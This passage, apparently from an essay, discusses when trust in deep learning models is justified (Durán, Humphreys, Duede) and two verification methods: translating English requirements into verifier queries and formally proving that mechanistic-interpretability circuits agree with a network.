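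Accuracy alone is not enough on this view. In 2016, two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. It reached an AUC of 0.954. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was genuine. Durán objects that the network had no connection with research on crime, so its accuracy gave no reason to believe that someone with a particular face was a criminal. (A robustness proof would not have helped, since it would only have shown that the label "criminal" survives small changes to the photograph.)

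The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected to this approach because a system can be right nearly all the time and still make rare errors with grave consequences. Durán has replied with conditions intended to prevent such errors. Proved properties could help, because a proof rules out a particular error however rarely it would occur, but somebody has to think of the error first. Durán leaves open how to weigh conflicting indicators, so two careful people could disagree about whether to trust a system given the same evidence.

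In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but argues that no familiar kind of justification explains why. Deep learning's overall track record doesn't provide the justification, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. A single model's test results aren't enough either, partly because of underspecification and partly because some real data contain many extreme cases that a test may miss.

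Duede also does not think that trust in a network reduces to trust in an instrument or an expert. A thermometer relies on a known physical process, and a simulation carries out a procedure based on theory. We normally presume that experts follow the good practices of their field. Scientists know much less about how a trained network arrives at its outputs.

Duede accepts that a network hides nothing in the mathematical sense, since anyone can read its weights, but argues that people can't interpret the weights in terms of the network's subject matter and so can't tell when it will fail. Formal verification seems to solve part of this problem, because a verifier derives a guarantee from the weights without anyone having to interpret them. If the proof is correct, people can trust the verified property for the same reason they trust any other proven result, but Duede's problem remains for everything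 else the network does.

### Translating ordinary sentences

Experts could contribute more requirements if they didn't have to write formulas. Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, use other AI models to translate requirements from English. One of their examples is "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." The beak appears in a different place in each photograph, so no fixed list of pixels can express this. Their method has four steps:

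1. A language model extracts the object, "bird beak", and the action, "occlude".
2. An image model draws a box around the beak in a particular photograph.
3. The user approves or rejects the box.
4. A program writes a query that covers every permitted change inside the box.

The language models identified the object and the action correctly in 85% to 100% of cases. Finding the object in a photograph was harder, with the best single setting succeeding in 55% of cases and at least one setting succeeding in 83%. Credit data required no search because each feature is a separate input, and the method always identified the right feature.

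The part of the image that may change comes from a person's request, so this part of the standard is independent of the network. The required output is not. The English sentence asks for a correct classification, but for an image x the query requires

N(x′) = N(x)

where N is the network and x′ is any permitted altered image. As with any unlabelled robustness requirement, N can pass by repeating a mistake, which a label from a bird expert would prevent. The label would not help if the requirement itself were wrong, for example if two species differ mainly in their beaks.

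### Proving properties of internal circuits

Another possible source of specifications is the inside of the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by finding a circuit, a small part of the network that produces the behaviour. They usually test a proposed circuit by fixing the rest of the network at constant values and comparing outputs on sampled inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove agreement throughout a region:

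‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in the region

The proof works by joining the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input. It addresses a weakness of sampling, because circuits found from samples stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the input.

Proving that a circuit agrees with a network doesn't show that the circuit is the only explanation. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It adds the outputs of six parts, with 1 + 1 = 0, and always returns x₂. The first part returns x₂, the second returns x₁, and the fourth returns x₁ + x₂. The first part alone reproduces the network exactly. So do the second and fourth together, since x₁ + x₁ + x₂ = x₂. Both circuits are minimal, in that removing any part makes them fail, but they describe different calculations. Choosing the circuit with fewer parts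 would favour the first, but a shorter explanation may not describe what the network mainly relies on.

These proofs use the network itself as the standard, so a faithful circuit repeats any mistakes the network makes. The neuron patterns used to specify handwritten digits were somewhat more independent of the network because they started from people's labels, but they also relied on the network's own units.

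A verified circuit could still lead to an independent specification if it is small enough for an expert to read. A doctor who saw that a circuit lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma would recognise the mistake and could write a constraint against it. The proof would show that the full network behaves almost the same way throughout the region, but the doctor would need medical knowledge to recognise that this behaviour is wrong.
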